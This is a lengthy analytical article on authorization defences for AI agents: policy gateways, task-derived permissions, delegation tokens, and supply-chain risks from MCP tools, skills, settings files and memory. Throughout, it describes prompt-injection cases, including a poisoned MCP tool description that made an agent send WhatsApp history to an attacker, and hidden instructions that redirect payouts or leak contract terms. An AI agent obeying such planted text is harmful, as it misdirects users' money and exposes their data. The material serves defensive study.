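LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model supplies, in common cases check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. That check rejects an amount that isn't a number, but it accepts an attacker's account number because it has the same form as a merchant's. Developers can add human approval, which is off by default. They can also attach functions that observe a call, but these can't block it. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name, and if the tool doesn't exist, it reports this to the model and doesn't treat it as a security event. Developers who use Stripe's toolkit can restrict the agent to certain actions and give it a key with limited rights. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer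 or redirect address the model chooses.

An agent built with these products becomes a confused deputy by default only if its developer gives it tools with real effects and adds no check. The audit doesn't show how many developers do that. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service and claims no registrable vulnerability. Stripe's remote server was outside the audit and may make further checks, and later versions of the software may behave differently.

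It would also be unfair to expect a framework to ship with a list of every customer's approved accounts. But a framework could refuse to run a payment tool until the operator supplies a policy, and none of the three does this by default.

### ScopeGate and the unapproved account

In the previous section's example, a compromised agent tries to redirect a merchant's earnings from `acct_MERCHANT_001` to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, blocked that payout. It compares each call with the operator's policy, without using a language model.

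1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. It lists the one for changing payout accounts, so the call continues. A misspelled or unlisted tool would fail here.
2. Authorization: every restricted argument must have an approved value. The merchant's account is the only approved one, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the tool never runs.
3. Money ceiling: the call doesn't get this far. In a payment or refund, the amount would have to be a finite number between zero and a fixed limit.
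4. Idempotency: some tools require a key that identifies the request, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat. The key has to come from trusted software, and ScopeGate refuses the call if it is missing.
5. Default deny: only a call that passes every check goes through, and an error in the check itself counts as a refusal.

When Mellafe Zuvic sent the identical call through LangChain's normal path, the simulated merchant's account changed. A companion test with LlamaIndex reproduced the gap.

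Two further tests checked whether attacks could get past ScopeGate. In the static test, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks, which included invisible characters in account names, lookalike letters, values of the wrong type and strange amounts. In the adaptive test, a language model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed requests and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.

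The zeros are not very surprising. If a rule accepts exactly one account number, an attacker who controls only the text of the request can't get a different number accepted unless the code has a bug. The tests are therefore mainly a search for bugs, and the static test found one in an earlier version of ScopeGate. That version accepted "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results, because it checked whether the amount was above the limit, and that comparison is always false for this value.

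Mellafe Zuvic also tested ScopeGate on live models, after finding that cheaper models attempt unauthorized calls more often than flagship ones. Two of the cheaper models received a request written like an ordinary update from a finance department, the style of a common e-mail fraud. Each attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every attempt.

Mellafe Zuvic simulated the payments in all these tests and wrote the tool, the policy and the prepared attacks alone. The code is public, so others can repeat the tests, but a hostile team with more time might get different results. The evidence that ScopeGate does not block legitimate work is even weaker. It wrongly refused none of ten harmless calls from the two live models, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with a true rate of wrongful refusal as high as about one in four. Harmless calls also pass easily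 when the tester already knows which values are legitimate.

The published algorithm also checks each call separately. Its spending limit applies to individual payments, so a hundred payments just under the limit would all pass unless another rule stopped them.

### Two requests that no list covers

If ScopeGate guarded the invoice agent's payment service, the subscription renewal would still go through, because ScopeGate has no information about what a payment is for.

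Requiring a matching purchase order would stop the renewal, and many companies already keep purchase orders. Checking the recipients of messages this way would be harder, because few companies keep a list of everyone their staff might reasonably want to write to.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to email a question about an invoice to a supplier's new accounts manager. Her address isn't on any list, so a strict policy blocks a reasonable email. If the policy accepts any address, hidden text can make the agent send the company's data anywhere. Accepting any address at the supplier's domain is a compromise, but it fails if a fraudster has taken over a mailbox there, and it blocks a manager who uses an outside bookkeeping firm. Copying the address from the invoice is unsafe because the attacker may have written the invoice. It would also break Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of a policy may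 come from the model's output, even indirectly.

The clerk's own request is a better source for the address, because the clerk has the right to choose the recipient. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument in general terms. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns it.

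### Permissions derived from the task

Several research systems do this, at different levels of detail. The coarsest is MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), which works with the permission categories that services already offer through OAuth. The agent submits its plan, software calculates the smallest set of categories the plan needs, and the user approves any that are new. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system asked for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one smallest set. If one permission covers all mail and another covers all files, and either would do for the task, neither is obviously the lesser privilege.

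MiniScope doesn't solve the e-mail problem, because once the agent has permission to send mail, MiniScope lets it send more mail to any address. Zhu and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for asking the user fewer questions.

#### PAuth

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, also checks the values. In the main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000.

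The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted language. This model receives the task and the tool descriptions but no outside content, so nobody can insert instructions into its input through a web page or an invoice. Conventional software then uses the program to determine which call the bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to the user's Citi account, for a quarter of the balance Citi reports, and only if that balance exceeds $1,000.

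When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records the value and the calculation it came from. The agent attaches the envelope to its payment request. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates $300 and compares the result with the request. If the request is for $301, or for $300 to somebody else, Chase asks the user for explicit approval.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for testing prompt injection. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing a value, using another tool or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634, meaning that it asked the user. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user, and all 100 did after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. For example,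 one original task told the agent to update next month's rent payment without giving the new rent, and the rewritten version specified 1,200.

The exact matching makes most of this result predictable, as with ScopeGate. The language model's translation is the uncertain step, and two of the researchers checked it by hand for all 100 tasks. They concede that the tasks were mostly clear and self-contained, which helped. A mistranslation will usually cause an unnecessary question, because a bad call gets through only if the mistranslated rule happens to match the attacker's values.

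PAuth would probably catch the subscription renewal. A request to pay the week's approved invoices does not call for a subscription payment, so the payment service would prompt the clerk. But the restricted language has no loops, so a request that covers an unknown number of invoices might be hard to express in it. The clerk might have to name each invoice.

Whether PAuth accepts the new e-mail recipient depends on where the address comes from. It accepts an address that the clerk types. Sharma and colleagues also consider a task to e-mail the third address in a contacts file. The mail service can't predict that address, so it asks the user. Alternatively, the agent can look up the address, add it to the task in highlighted text and have the user sign the new version. Both methods rely on the user reading carefully.

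PAuth also requires either services to change how they work or an organisation to run a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens. Every service involved receives the text of the task, because it can't otherwise check whether the agent is following the task.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets permissions change while the agent works. A language model reads the task and writes an initial policy, which lists the permitted tools and values. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the old one didn't, and any other change needs approval. A solver, which is conventional software for settling logical questions of this kind, compares the two policies.

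In their example, a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in an e-mail, which are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs new permissions to read mail and post to Slack, so someone must approve them. Once the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the policy narrows to allow messages only to alice. This change needs no approval. One of the recent messages then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction misleads the model that writes the policy, permission to e-mail the stranger would expand the policy, so it can't take effect without approval.

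On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Both tests simulated a careless user by approving every expansion of the policy. The initial policy accounted for most of the reduction on AgentDojo, bringing the rate down to 2.5% without any updates. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions.

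*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its own policy. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the policy could still be relaxed if the user approves whatever appears on the screen.

The solver also can't close one gap, because it checks whether a policy has become broader, not whether it is right. Suppose the approved policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and an attacker supplies a false Slack name for the user. Restricting messages to the attacker's account would count as a narrowing and take effect automatically. Choi and colleagues' attacks with false data, which contain no instructions, would suit this purpose. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, and they removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing.

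Progent handles the new e-mail recipient much as PAuth does. An address in the clerk's request can go into the initial policy, and one that appears later needs approval unless the policy already covers it. Whether the renewal passes depends on the initial policy. Progent's rules concern tools and their arguments, so a policy that allows payments to every approved supplier also allows the renewal.

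The 6% of updates that needed approval in Progent is not directly comparable to the 29 of 100 tasks that raised a question in PAuth, because an update and a task are different units. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating these systems. It proposes measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented.

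Deriving permissions from the task also depends on the task being clear. Sharma and colleagues assume that it is, and suggest that an agent could restate an unclear request for the user to confirm. If the clerk had asked the agent to "keep invoicing running smoothly", renewing the subscription would arguably be part of the job. The clerk may never have considered whether the agent should renew it, in which case no software could infer the answer from the request.

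## Agent identity and chains of delegation

Even when the clerk's request is clear, the payment service doesn't receive it directly. The clerk instructs the agent, which may pass part of the job to another agent, and the service receives only the final call. It has to use whatever evidence comes with that call to decide whether to pay.

OpenAI says an access request should establish who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, and how another system can verify the answers. The invoice agent might present a token signed by the company's identity service. The token would show that this copy of the agent is working for the clerk and may pay the week's approved invoices, up to $10,000, before five o'clock.

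The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has started working on this problem. In the minutes of a June IETF meeting, *WIMSE Interim* (2026), an editor of a draft on agents argues that identity has to come first because nobody can reason about authorization without it.

### Impersonation and delegation

The payment service can't distinguish an agent that impersonates the clerk from the clerk. An agent with delegated authority keeps its own identity, so the service receives both the agent's name and the clerk's.

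*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard usually known as RFC 8693, supports both impersonation and delegation. A program sends an authorization server a token for the party the work is for, and can include another for the party doing the work. The server returns a new token. When an agent works for a clerk, the new token names only the clerk under impersonation, while under delegation it names the clerk as the subject and the agent in an extra field, `act`.

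Both tokens might permit the same payments. But if the agent pays a fraudster while impersonating the clerk, the payment log contains only the clerk's name, and investigators may question her about a payment she never saw. The payment service also can't set a lower limit for the agent than for the clerk, or suspend one without the other. The advantage of impersonation is that it works with old software that can only handle one user per request.

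When an agent passes work on, the `act` fields nest, with the current agent on the outside and earlier ones inside. Under the standard, services base their decisions on the subject and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. A long chain therefore leaves a useful record but doesn't affect what the payment service allows. An exchange can produce a token with less authority, but the standard doesn't require this at every step. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't in itself narrow the authority passed along it.

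### Task tokens and the IETF draft

OpenAI's task token, which the harness exchanges for narrower credentials, is a form of delegation. OpenAI also recommends that the system verify the agent and tie the task to the person who requested it when work starts, check consequential actions as they come up, and let temporary authority expire when the task ends. After an incident, it recommends that responders revoke the narrowest authority affected and confirm that any work the agent delegated has also stopped.

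*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how to build such a system mostly from existing standards. It treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for running software that needs its own identity. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and a credential that expires. When the agent acts for a user, its access token names both. The paper advises against permanent API keys because they work for anyone who copies them and don't convey an identity.

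They also recommend transaction tokens for services made up of several smaller programs. If these programs pass the agent's access token among themselves, a thief might find it in a log file and use it to start another payment. A transaction token is valid for only one transaction with fixed details, so a token for a $600 payment can't be used to pay $6,000. This protects the request only after it arrives, so if the agent asked for the wrong amount, the token will contain that amount.

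The draft doesn't cover how to turn a request in ordinary language into permissions, which is the problem PAuth and Progent address. It assumes that a planning step does this before the agent asks for access.

In its August guide, OpenAI described the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as an individual proposal. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted it, and the draft's record, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists a working-group document named draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still far from being a standard. In the first days of September, the group's mailing list (IETF, 2026) carried a new individual proposal for narrowing authority along chains of agents and a long thread about tying an authorized call to its specific arguments. Both questions seem to be unsettled.

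### A budget passed down a chain

Suppose that at 9:00 the clerk authorizes the invoice agent to spend up to $10,000 on the week's approved invoices. By 10:00 it has paid $4,000. It then passes three stationery invoices to a sub-agent, which may spend up to $1,500, may pay only one supplier and may not delegate further. The sub-agent pays the first invoice, for $600, at 10:20. At 10:30 the clerk learns that somebody forged several of the approvals, so she revokes the grant. A minute later the sub-agent tries to pay the second invoice, for $500.

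The payment service should refuse, because the sub-agent's authority comes from the agent's, which comes from the clerk's. By then the two agents have paid out $4,600, and revocation doesn't recover that money.

The table shows how much a hijacked sub-agent could spend if parts of this arrangement were missing. The amounts hold if the payment service keeps one running total for the clerk's $10,000 and the main agent makes no payments after 10:00. Those in the last column also depend on the sub-agent having spent only $600 when the clerk revokes the grant.

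| Did the agent narrow the grant? | Does revocation reach the sub-agent? | Most it could spend from 10:00 to 10:30 | Most it could still spend after 10:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1,500 | $0 |
| Yes | No | $1,500 | $900 |
| No | Yes | $6,000 | $0 |
| No | No | $6,000 | $5,400 |

Without narrowing, the sub-agent could also pay any supplier covered by the clerk's grant, instead of only the stationery supplier.

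Revocation can easily fail to spread down the chain of delegation, because agent software often queues work. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) note in *DelegateGuard* that a sub-agent may start work after someone has cancelled the task it belongs to. Their system therefore refuses an action if anyone has revoked any grant further up the chain. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A stopped agent's token may remain valid at another service, and revoking a token doesn't halt work already under way.

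Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a revocation notice doesn't arrive. If the sub-agent's token lasted five minutes and the issuer stopped renewing it at 10:30, the token would stop working by 10:35. That might still be too late, since a $900 payment takes only a second. Kasselman and colleagues see short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, but they also require any service that receives a revocation notice to stop relying on earlier decisions.

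If the agent had already spent $9,500 of its $10,000 limit, giving a sub-agent a $1,500 limit would lower the limit but still allow more spending than the $500 remaining. Muruaga proves that the potential damage can't grow along a chain, provided each agent inherits the amount already used above it. The limit then never rises from one agent to the next and the amount used never falls, so the difference between them can't increase. The proof covers only a single line of delegation from the user. It doesn't cover an agent with $6,000 left that gives two sub-agents $4,000 each, so the payment service also needs a running total for the whole grant.

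### What agent software provides by default

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, looked at whether widely used agent software provides these protections. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output, and require that the agent still can't exceed the authority someone delegated to it. They derive eight requirements from this:

- Every grant traces back to a human.
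- Authority can only narrow at each step.
- A token works only for the software that received it.
- Credentials are short-lived.
- Keys change automatically.
- Revocation promptly reaches the services that enforce it.
- The log shows who delegated each action, and reveals tampering.
- Software outside the model makes the authorization decisions.

The agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of these requirements by default. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) met some of them, at least partly. For example, they limit each token to a particular server, but they don't narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards and found that none covers all eight requirements, though together they contain most of the necessary parts.

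The evidence varies in quality. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but they only read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the specification of MCP. Two of their tables are also inconsistent about MCP. One lists partial support for key changes and revocation but none for logging, while the other lists partial support for logging but none for key changes and revocation. The LangGraph finding is better supported because it matches Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit.

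Deployed systems may have more basic problems. Dantuluri and Sundi cite Zhou and colleagues' survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication. Limiting a token's permissions does little to protect a server that doesn't require a token.

They also built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each step and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it held a copy of the main agent's token. The gap is this large mostly because of the set-up, since a token that permits everything reaches every action in the simulation, however many there are. A more useful result is that the sub-agent's reach matched the size of its task and did not grow with the surrounding system.

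The tests didn't use a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product in this area. They haven't released the broker's code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the results. Their requirement also doesn't stop a hijacked sub-agent from misusing the authority it has.

### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

The invoice agent needs to read suppliers' bank details to pay them, and it may need to email questions about invoices. If it can email any address, it can send every supplier's bank details to a stranger. Neither reading the details nor sending the email exceeds its permissions, so a check that looks at each call separately won't stop it. Two agents can also split the work, with one copying the details into a shared file and the other sending the file.

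Muruaga, an independent researcher, proposes a gateway outside the model that remembers what the agents have done during a session. An action goes ahead only if it passes six checks:

1. Identity: the caller is a verified member of the chain.
2. Scope: the action is within the caller's grant and remaining budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
3. Context: the request belongs to this task, so nobody can reuse it in another.
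4. Approval: a high-impact action has a single-use approval for that exact action.
5. Evidence: the log is available to record the action.
6. Intent: the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

The budget would also catch the hundred payments just under the limit that ScopeGate lets through, provided it counts all payments in the session.

Muruaga reports results from 3,154 test instances that measure different things. Of these, 1,454 were attack cases from the benchmarks InjecAgent and ASB, which Muruaga ran against the rules without a live model. Another 609 came from AgentDojo, where a script inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. A further 949 AgentDojo runs, which overlap with the 609, measured how much useful work the agent could still do. The rest were 99 invented delegation chains and 43 variants of attacks that Muruaga designed.

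| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (InjecAgent, 544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent, 510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Destroying data or files (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway is good at stopping data theft because theft requires reading data and then sending it. Direct harm often takes only one permitted call with a bad value, such as a payment to the wrong account. Muruaga leaves those cases to checks on the values, which ScopeGate and PAuth provide.

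Muruaga proves that forbidden combinations can't occur if the list of them is complete and the gateway handles requests one at a time. The first condition is demanding, because when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempted data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded.

The user's declared task can also permit a forbidden pair of actions if the job requires both. The invoice agent must read bank details and send e-mail, so the rule would either block legitimate work or stop protecting the company. Dividing actions more finely might help, for instance by treating e-mail to known suppliers separately from other e-mail.

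The gateway reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human approved the high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could approve them. It also keeps no history between sessions, so an agent can read confidential data in one session and send it in the next. This attack worked in Muruaga's own tests.

The benchmark results are weak evidence on whether tracking combinations is better than setting narrow permissions. In a matched AgentDojo test, an earlier version of Progent with hand-written policies also stopped every attack, with similar effects on useful work. Only the 99 invented chains tested delegation over several steps. All gave the expected result, which mainly shows that the code implements its rules correctly.

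### The limits of narrowing authority

Even a narrow grant must include the destinations to which the task needs to send information. Tran-Truong and colleagues examine this with DelegateGuard, which limits each agent's purpose, the types of data it may handle, its operations and destinations, and how far it may delegate. A sub-agent's grant may not exceed its parent's on any of these.

In one example, an agent asks a sub-agent to format a summary of a confidential contract. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send its restrictive terms to an outside web address. DelegateGuard blocks this because the sub-agent may send its work only to the user.

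The tests combined five office workflows, three places to hide an instruction and three types of violation, for a total of 45 attacks. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them, respectively. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt, as expected, because each action fell outside the permissions granted to the sub-agent.

In longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9. All nine came from the code-review workflow, where the agent has to post comments that outsiders can read. A hijacked agent can put the details of an undisclosed security flaw in a comment and post it exactly where the task requires.

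Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this problem affects any system that ignores what a message contains and how much it contains. If a harmless comment and a comment with a secret in it are the same in everything the system checks, it must permit both or block both. Narrowing the grant further would only stop the agent from doing its job.

An agent could also hide a little information in a payment's reference field, which the recipient can read, even while paying the right supplier the right amount.

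Checking the content of outgoing messages is possible but difficult. A monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because they involved sending confidential information to people who were supposed to have it.

In a separate test of complete workflows, data leaked in 20% of attacked runs with either DelegateGuard or a simple list of permitted destinations. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after somebody had cancelled its task or sent the wrong type of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them all.

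Narrowing also can't correct a mistake in the original grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, the system enforced the grant as written, and 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

These experiments used much weaker models than companies would now choose for important work, so how often those models followed malicious instructions isn't a good guide to current agents. The proof doesn't depend on the model. DelegateGuard works only if every message, tool call and memory write passes through it and trusted software labels the data correctly.

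### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift, a chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites and connects to the companies' other systems, including their Salesforce customer databases. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from these connections.

That month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers had exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Google later found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read e-mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

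The model played no part in this. Salesforce received valid tokens and accepted the attackers as Drift.

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, so it doesn't establish who is acting. A sender-constrained token works only if the caller also proves that it holds a particular private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But Dantuluri and Sundi found that a stolen token did work in their broker when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. Sender-constrained tokens are therefore only as secure as their keys, and a thief who breaks into a company's token store may find the keys there too.

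Tokens with narrower permissions would probably have reduced the damage, since a website chat agent rarely needs to export a whole customer database. Short lifetimes would have helped less if the thief also had refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire. Revocation can be immediate once someone orders it, but someone has to notice the theft first. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft.

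Drift's separate identity made the response easier, because a company could search its logs for activity by the Drift connection and cut off that connection without locking out its staff. If Drift had impersonated individual employees, the attackers' requests would have been much harder to separate from the employees' own.

### Messages from other agents

An agent with a genuine identity can also mislead another agent. Suppose a procurement agent tells the invoice agent that a manager has approved an invoice. A digital signature can prove that the procurement agent sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the manager approved the invoice. If a fraudster's e-mail has fooled the procurement agent, the agent will sign the false message just as it would a true one.

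More agents don't necessarily provide more evidence. The procurement agent might report the approval to a budgeting agent, and the invoice agent might then receive messages about it from both. If the invoice agent counts these as two confirmations, it will be more confident than it should be, because both messages are based on the same fraudulent e-mail.

Muruaga treats messages from sub-agents as data that can never authorize an action. Authorization has to come from signed records that the agents can't alter. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard against hostile messages between agents and against instructions hidden in documents and in shared memory. It blocked the same proportion of each type of attack, because it checks what an agent is trying to do, regardless of what prompted it.

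The same approach stops a message from giving an agent new authority, but a false message can still lead the agent to misuse the authority it already has. To guard against that, when the procurement agent reports an approval, the invoice agent could look it up in the purchasing system instead of trusting the message. The payment service could make the same check and refuse to pay if it found no approval. PAuth's signed envelopes similarly let a bank verify another bank's figure without trusting the agent that delivers it.

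Checking every message between agents this way would be slow and often pointless. If one agent tells another that a report is ready, the second can open the report. The check is worth making before a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider, and it has to use a source that the sending agent can't change.

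## Tools, settings, memory and earlier output that the agent takes as reliable

An invoice agent that checks every approval at its source still depends on text that nobody thinks of as a message. This includes the lookup tool's description, a settings file explaining how the company handles invoices, and the notes in the agent's memory from last week. Another program may also have sorted the invoices before the agent opens them. Outsiders can often change this material, and the agent usually can't tell when they have.

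### Provenance

The provenance of a piece of content is where it came from and who could have changed it since. A company may have written its own payment rules, but if it keeps them in a folder where suppliers upload documents, any supplier could have edited the rules.

Agents easily lose information about where text came from. An e-mail program displays the sender separately from the message. A harness that copies the e-mail into the model's context may include the sender's name, but only as part of the same text, which an attacker can imitate. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that language models will trust anything that can send them "convincing sounding tokens". If the model later summarises the e-mail, the sender's name may disappear altogether.

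That claim is too strong for the best current models, which resist most hidden commands in their developers' tests. But a model that spots a suspicious command in an invoice may still follow a sentence in a settings file, because it is supposed to follow the settings. The harness presents that sentence as the company's even if a stranger wrote it.

| Source | Who can write it | When the agent reads it | What influence it gains |
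|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions and packages | The tool's developer, whoever runs its server, and the suppliers of any code it uses | When the harness connects to the tool | It can change how the model uses any tool, including other suppliers' |
| Project settings files | Anyone who can change the project's folder | When a run starts | It can give instructions and change how the harness itself behaves |
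| Stored memory | The agent, based on whatever it has read | At the start of later sessions | An outsider's claim can return as the agent's own note |
| Output of an earlier stage | An earlier agent or program, which may have read hostile text | When the next stage starts | It can direct a stage that has more authority |

### A tool that changed after approval

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called a server offers tools to an agent and sends the harness a description of each. The harness puts the descriptions into the model's context and runs the tool calls the model makes.

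Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description contains instructions meant for the model. Users often see only a short summary, while the model reads the full description. Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks, but it published demonstrations that others could check.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) describes the best-known example. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that they controlled. The second server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it. The next time this server started, it sent a different description of the tool, with instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's message history to a number chosen by the attacker.

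The attack did not require the agent to call the fact tool, because the harness had already put the tool's description into the context. Isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, since the server only supplied text. The agent took the harmful action through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had good reason to trust.

The user had two chances to stop this. The first was when they approved the fact tool, but the server later replaced the description they had approved. The second was a dialog asking the user to confirm the outgoing message. It showed a bare phone number and only the harmless beginning of the text.

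In another experiment, the attacker controlled no server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. This also worked, though it took more effort, and the agent leaked the user's contacts instead of the message history. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give less weight to a tool's output than to its description. If so, whoever writes the description has more influence over the agent than an ordinary outsider.

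The underlying weakness was still there about eleven months later. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP published in March, reports that the protocol has no integrity check for tool definitions and that clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the harness stores a checksum, a short value calculated from the tool's description, and rejects the tool if a later description gives a different value. This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack when the fact server restarted. But *MCP-38* lists attacks in which the description stays the same while the tool's code changes or an attacker compromises a package the tool depends on. A company can pin those packages too if it runs the tool itself, but if the tool runs on a supplier's server, the company can pin only what the server sends.

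Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review updates. Otherwise the company must choose between old flaws and unexamined changes.

### How common malicious packages are

Agents also load skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of work. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Of the malicious skills, 80.3% contained at least three of the weaknesses the researchers labelled.

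At that rate, a company that installed 20 skills at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. But companies don't choose at random, and a count of listings doesn't measure how many people installed each one. The confirmed cases also exclude any malicious skills that the researchers' methods missed.

The rate of malicious skills may also change within a short time. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills it collected from real registries. A registry could quickly remove most of them, and a single new campaign could replace them.

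Registry checks help, but not enough to make a listing reliable. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in a large collection, and manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that claim to run security checks. Scanners seem to do better against familiar attacks. In *MalSkillBench*, the VirusTotal scanning service caught 87.9% of the malicious skills from real registries but 21.6% of those in the full benchmark, which consists mostly of generated examples.

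An honest supplier's server can also be dangerous, because a flaw in it can give an attacker control of what the agent reads. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2%. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers reachable from the internet, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found now have entries in a public register. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so this doesn't mean that 68 servers were vulnerable.

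### Settings that arrive with the project

Coding agents read a lot of text that outsiders can write. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists review comments, documentation, error messages, release notes and web pages, and advises developers to treat everything in a code repository as untrusted when an agent processes it. Settings files need particular care because the harness reads some of them directly, before the model can check them.

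When a developer opens her own project, she or her colleagues probably wrote its settings. An automated pipeline may instead open a change proposed by a stranger, whose version can contain different settings in a file with the same name and location.

Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had weaker safeguards when it ran unattended, where it needed stronger ones. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), the agent asked a user at the keyboard to trust a folder before it loaded the folder's settings, but it trusted the folder automatically when it ran unattended. A malicious settings file could therefore make the machine run an attacker's code. This part of the flaw didn't depend on persuading the model, so even a model immune to manipulation wouldn't have prevented it.

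Google rated the advisory, which also covers a second flaw, 10.0 for severity, the maximum score. Since version 0.39.1, unattended runs have needed an explicit declaration of trust too. Google warned that this would break some existing pipelines.

An operator who reviews only trusted colleagues' code can now set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. An operator who handles strangers' code should first follow Google's advice on securing the pipeline, then set the same variable. Setting the variable records that somebody made a decision, which is an improvement, but a hurried operator could set it just to get the pipeline working again.

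### Notes from earlier sessions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads memory from earlier sessions when it starts, according to *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security vendor Adversa AI. This saves users from repeating explanations, but it also means that text from outside sources can carry over into later sessions.

Suppose the invoice agent reads an e-mail on Monday saying that a supplier has changed banks, and saves the new account number in its notes. On Friday it finds the number there, with no record of who sent it or that nobody verified the change. The agent might have questioned the e-mail, but it has less reason to question what looks like its own earlier conclusion. Deleting the e-mail in the meantime wouldn't have removed the note.

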